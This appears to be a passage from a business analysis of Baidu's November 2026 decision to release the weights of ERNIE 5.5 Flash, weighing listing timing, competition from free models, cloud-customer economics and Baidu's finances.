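The reorganisation suggests that Li made the decision. 王圆磊 argues that Li had been gradually taking back command of the models because Baidu had spent heavily on research and earned too little from it. The reporting lines support the claim about command, but the motive is the commentator's interpretation. Sun may have recommended open weights, but Li would still have needed a reason to agree. If he was impatient for revenue, he would have wanted to know how a free model could bring some in.

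### The Hong Kong listing came first

Baidu's shares have traded in New York since 2005 and in Hong Kong, under a secondary listing, since 2021. In August 2026, its managers said they planned to make Hong Kong a primary listing by the end of the year. One could easily read the November releases as an effort to show progress before the change.

Baidu announced on 27 August that its change to a primary listing would take effect on 1 September, according to 李娜娜, more than nine weeks before the Base came out. A primary listing can let investors in mainland China buy the shares through a trading link with Hong Kong, and on the exchanges' usual timetable Baidu could have qualified for that link as early as 7 September. Baidu therefore no longer had a listing change to prepare for by November.

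Baidu may still have wanted to impress investors in general. It released the Base and launched the Preview just before its results, and Kunlunxin's listing was still ahead. If so, the effect was small. On 17 November, the day after the results, Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell more than 7% to a record low of HK$69.70. 快马财媒 blames the replacement of profitable advertising by cloud contracts that need expensive chips and buildings. Giving away a model would hardly reassure investors who were worried about that. Baidu also appealed to shareholders more directly. It had bought back $373 million of its shares since the start of the year and planned to announce its first dividend by the end of 2026.

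### Giving away what others give away

Citing unnamed industry observers, ChinaTechNews attributes the release of the Base to domestic competition driven by the popularity of open models such as DeepSeek's. DeepSeek did prompt Baidu's first change of policy in 2025. By November 2026, competition had a simpler effect: Baidu had less to lose by opening its own models.

Baidu gave up little profit by opening the Preview's weights, because customers could already get similar models for free. If it had kept the model closed and charged much more than the cost of running it, most of its customers could have moved to DeepSeek's, Tencent's or Xiaomi's Flash model. Baidu had already set its prices close to DeepSeek's.

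This fits Baidu's choice of a Flash model and its practice since mid-2025 of opening small and specialised models while keeping the large new ones closed. At Baidu World it launched two more models for particular uses, one for deep reasoning in search and one for facial expressions in generated video. It offered both through Qianfan, and reports of the launch mention no downloadable weights. Baidu had developed the reasoning model for its own search engine, which must answer huge numbers of people quickly, so a competitor might have learned more from it than from another general-purpose Flash model.

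If free rivals left Baidu little reason to protect its Flash model, the same was true of its flagship, ERNIE 5.1, because DeepSeek, Tencent, Xiaomi and Moonshot AI had published their flagships. Yet Baidu kept ERNIE 5.1 closed, perhaps because it comes from the even more expensive ERNIE 5.0, or because the company saw little benefit in publishing a six-month-old model. Having little to lose can explain why nothing stopped Baidu from opening ERNIE 5.5 Flash, but Baidu still needed something to gain. The most likely motives are its cloud business and the wish to restore ERNIE's reputation.

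### Customers who can now leave

Baidu did give something up, because a company that used the Preview through Qianfan in mid-November can now run the same model on its own server. An agent task that reads 2 million tokens and writes 200,000 costs about $0.79 on Qianfan at busy hours and $0.39 at quiet ones. Suppose a private server costs $20 an hour and can write up to 20 million tokens in that time (both figures are invented). It could then handle up to 100 of these tasks an hour, for as little as $0.20 each.

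| Qianfan price | Cost per task | Tasks per hour at which the server costs the same | Share of its capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy hours | $0.79 | 25 | 25% |
| Quiet hours | $0.39 | 51 | 51% |
| Quiet hours with the launch discount | $0.20 | 100 | 100% |

Only companies with heavy, steady use would save money by moving to private servers, so Baidu risks losing some of its largest customers first. The launch discount removes the incentive to move during quiet hours, but it is temporary. Agents add to the risk because a private server can reuse its KV cache, while Qianfan's published prices include no discount for cached text.

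Some of these customers could already have left for a different free model, but they would have had to rewrite their instructions and repeat their tests. Moving the same model to another server is much easier. By publishing the weights, Baidu made it simpler to leave Qianfan, even for customers who are happy with ERNIE. This added to the risk of losing customers that Baidu already faced from free rivals.

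Other cloud companies can also host Baidu's model and charge less than Baidu does, just as the cheapest host of Xiaomi's model charges less than Xiaomi. Baidu still earns something if a departing customer or an outside host rents Baidu's GPUs, and it could take a share of sales on its own marketplace, but it earns nothing from a customer who moves to Alibaba's cloud.

### Li's argument about money

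In 2024, Li argued that only a closed model earns a developer enough to pay for chips, researchers and the next model. Baidu's release partly fits that argument, since the company opened its cheaper model and kept the flagship for paying customers. But Baidu also sells the Preview to businesses, the market Li had reserved for closed models.

The release doesn't fit Li's 2025 position either. When he announced that ERNIE 4.5 would be open, he said that opening the best models helps them spread, but in November 2026 Baidu opened a model below its best. A third rule, charging for what competitors can't match and giving away the rest, would fit better, but Li has not stated it. That rule also makes sense only if customers will pay more for ERNIE 5.1 than for the free flagships, and Baidu doesn't publish ERNIE 5.1's revenue.

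The 2026 accounts weaken the claim that Baidu needs closed models to pay for its research. Its AI business brought in 40 billion of its 129.1 billion yuan in revenue in 2025, and this year's growth came from cloud infrastructure, a large part of it rented hardware. According to 快马财媒, Li thinks applications will earn more in the long run than selling computing power or tokens. If he is right, fees for access to a Flash model would never have mattered much. But application revenue did not grow in the year to September, so the results do not yet support his view.

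Baidu's total revenue has fallen since its peak of 134.6 billion yuan in 2023, and its newer cloud business is less profitable than search advertising. The company used to earn a gross margin of more than 70% on search advertising, according to 快马财媒, while cloud contracts require it to buy chips, build data centres and pay for electricity. Over the year to the third quarter, the group's gross margin fell from 41.2% to 35.4% and its gross profit fell by 1.9 billion yuan. Baidu cut research and development spending by 7%. Li's worry about who pays for the next model is therefore more pressing than in 2024, though mainly because of advertising.

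Baidu can afford, for now, to earn nothing from ERNIE 5.5 Flash. It held 276.6 billion yuan in cash and investments at the end of September, according to 凤凰网科技's *百度第三季度营收308.1亿元 核心AI新业务收入132亿元* (2026). Its finance chief, He Haijian, said in November 2025 that the company had put more than 100 billion yuan into AI since March 2023, as reported in Yicai Global's *Chinese Internet Giant Baidu Turns Profits Into USD1.6 Billion Loss*. Before counting its debts, Baidu could spend that much again and still have well over half of its reserves.
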